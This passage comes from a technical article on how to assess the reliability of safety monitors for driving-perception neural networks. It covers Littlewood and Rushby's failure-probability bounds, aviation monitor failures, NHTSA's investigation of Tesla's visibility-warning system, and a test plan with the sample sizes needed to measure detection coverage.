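The formula doesn't need the covariance term that two ordinary channels would require, because B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand. Knowing that B has a fault therefore doesn't change the probability that A will fail on a particular demand.

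In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and one mistake could spoil both estimates, such as a misunderstanding of what the system must do. Littlewood and Rushby add a number C for such shared causes:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates of the two probabilities. With values that Littlewood and Rushby consider plausible, the bound is 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002. Lowering both estimates to 0.0001 would reduce the product to 0.00000001, but the bound would still be about 0.00001 because C alone is 0.00001.

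*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) offers a way to combine the estimates without assuming that the assessors' beliefs about the two channels are independent. The assessors multiply the two claimed bounds and add their doubts about each. If they are 95% sure that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90% sure that p_B is below 0.0001, they can be at least 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

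By a similar formula, the rate of silent failures with a monitor is at most M + F × P_B, where M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two systems share, such as a sensor, F is the main system's failure rate, and P_B is the probability that the monitor has a fault. If M is small and P_B is 0.001, the monitor reduces the bound on silent failures almost a thousandfold.

This argument almost never applies to monitor networks. Littlewood and Rushby write that a single failure in testing invalidates the claim, and engineers must then replace the channel. The monitor networks in the experiments described earlier all missed some failures, so their p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than the failure rate of the primary network alone. Such a monitor may still catch many failures, but the developer has to measure how many. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure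 on demand*, extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a monitor that misses a tenth of the failures is far from quasi-perfect.

Engineers also can't prove a monitor network correct, because nobody can write down exactly which images should set off the alarm. They can prove that a simple program follows a written rule, but the rule may not match the danger. In 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. As specified, a monitor treated such values as impossible and therefore as evidence of a failed data connection. The system reset the connection, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover.

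Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a rule matches the real event varies between situations, so engineers have to treat the match as a question of reliability rather than perfection. The pedestrian rule that Yang and Wang tested has this limitation, since a detector can label a pedestrian as a statue without breaking the rule.

Rules that connect a monitor to the main system can also make the monitor ineffective. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks had plenty. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer ignored that warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed. One of them still counted as healthy even though it could no longer send commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms.

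The lidar check in *Perception Simplex* comes closest to a fault-free channel for perception, but an engineer would still have to estimate how often the car meets conditions, such as fog, in which the check's proof doesn't hold.

### Tesla's warning system

NHTSA is investigating Tesla's degradation detection system, which Tesla introduced in 2021 when it began replacing the combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and a later update. Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to NHTSA.

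In the further crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the warning system failed at the same time as the driving system. It either did not recognise the poor visibility or warned the driver too late. For the driver, this is in effect a joint failure of the primary system and its monitor. NHTSA's documents don't establish whether the cause was shared training data, the shared cameras or something else.

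The crashes also aren't enough to calculate detection coverage, because crash records leave out the times when a warning came early enough for the driver to take over. The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Werling and colleagues argue that the gaps in the standards do not matter for systems that a driver supervises, because the driver is the fallback. The Tesla crashes show a weakness in this argument, since a driver who doesn't know the cameras are impaired has no particular reason to take over.

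In its letter of July 2026, NHTSA requested much of the missing evidence, with a deadline of 12 August. For two versions of the warning system, Tesla has to provide:

- the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, and the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in each;
- the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences;
- the alarm threshold, and the reasons for any changes to it.

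NHTSA also asks how much time passes between the first sign of poor visibility and the alert, which conditions the system cannot recognise, and whether updates that reduced unnecessary braking changed the number of missed hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, since an alert is of little use if the driver overlooks it.

### A test plan

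NHTSA's questions apply to almost any monitor. Together with the results in earlier sections, they suggest the following plan:

1. Define what counts as a failure and how early an alarm must come.
2. Freeze both networks and the alarm threshold.
3. Record data that neither network's developers have used, in other places if possible, and have different people label it.
4. Run both networks on the data, and count how many of the primary network's natural failures the monitor catches and how many correct outputs it rejects.
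5. Report the results separately for each condition, such as night, fog or partly hidden pedestrians.
6. Repeat the test after every update of either network.

Burton points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is not precise enough to test. In the first step, the developer therefore has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden a pedestrian the detector must find, and how many successive errors the car can tolerate. These choices also affect how the developer counts failures. If the detector misses the same person in 60 successive frames, the developer should count one failure, not 60.

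The number of failures determines how much the test can show. To demonstrate detection coverage of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the monitor has to catch all of 29 independent failures. If it misses one, the developer needs 46 failures, and if it misses five, 103. Demonstrating 99% coverage takes 299 failures without a miss. These numbers apply to each condition separately, so 300 failures in clear weather provide no evidence about fog. A conformal guarantee does not replace this test, because it also depends on failures that resemble those in use.

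Conditions can also interact, as Werling and colleagues illustrate with artificial data on how well a sensor detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. They first changed one factor at a time, in 100 experiments, and found no significant effect of the vehicle's angle. They then tried all 16 combinations of four factors, six times each, and found that the angle mattered. In the formula that generated the data, the angle has no effect at low speed and a strong effect at high speed. A monitor could likewise do well on dry nights and rainy days but badly on rainy nights.

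Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten factors with two levels each give 1,024 combinations, and 29 failures in each would total nearly 30,000. Werling and colleagues use expert knowledge to decide which combinations to leave out. Artificial failures can also help find weak combinations, but they cannot replace natural ones for measuring coverage.

The last step is expensive but hard to avoid. Morikawa and Matsubara note that engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining in detail, so they must revalidate the whole system. In the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, coverage dropped after the primary system was trained further, even though the monitor had not changed. Old test recordings also become less useful once developers have fixed the failures found in them, because the networks may then do better on those recordings than on the road.

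Cars already in use can supply new recordings, but a silent failure sets off no alarm to mark it for review. The developer has to find it another way, for example by looking for moments when the driver braked suddenly, or by fitting a few cars with an extra sensor and checking where it disagrees with the primary network.
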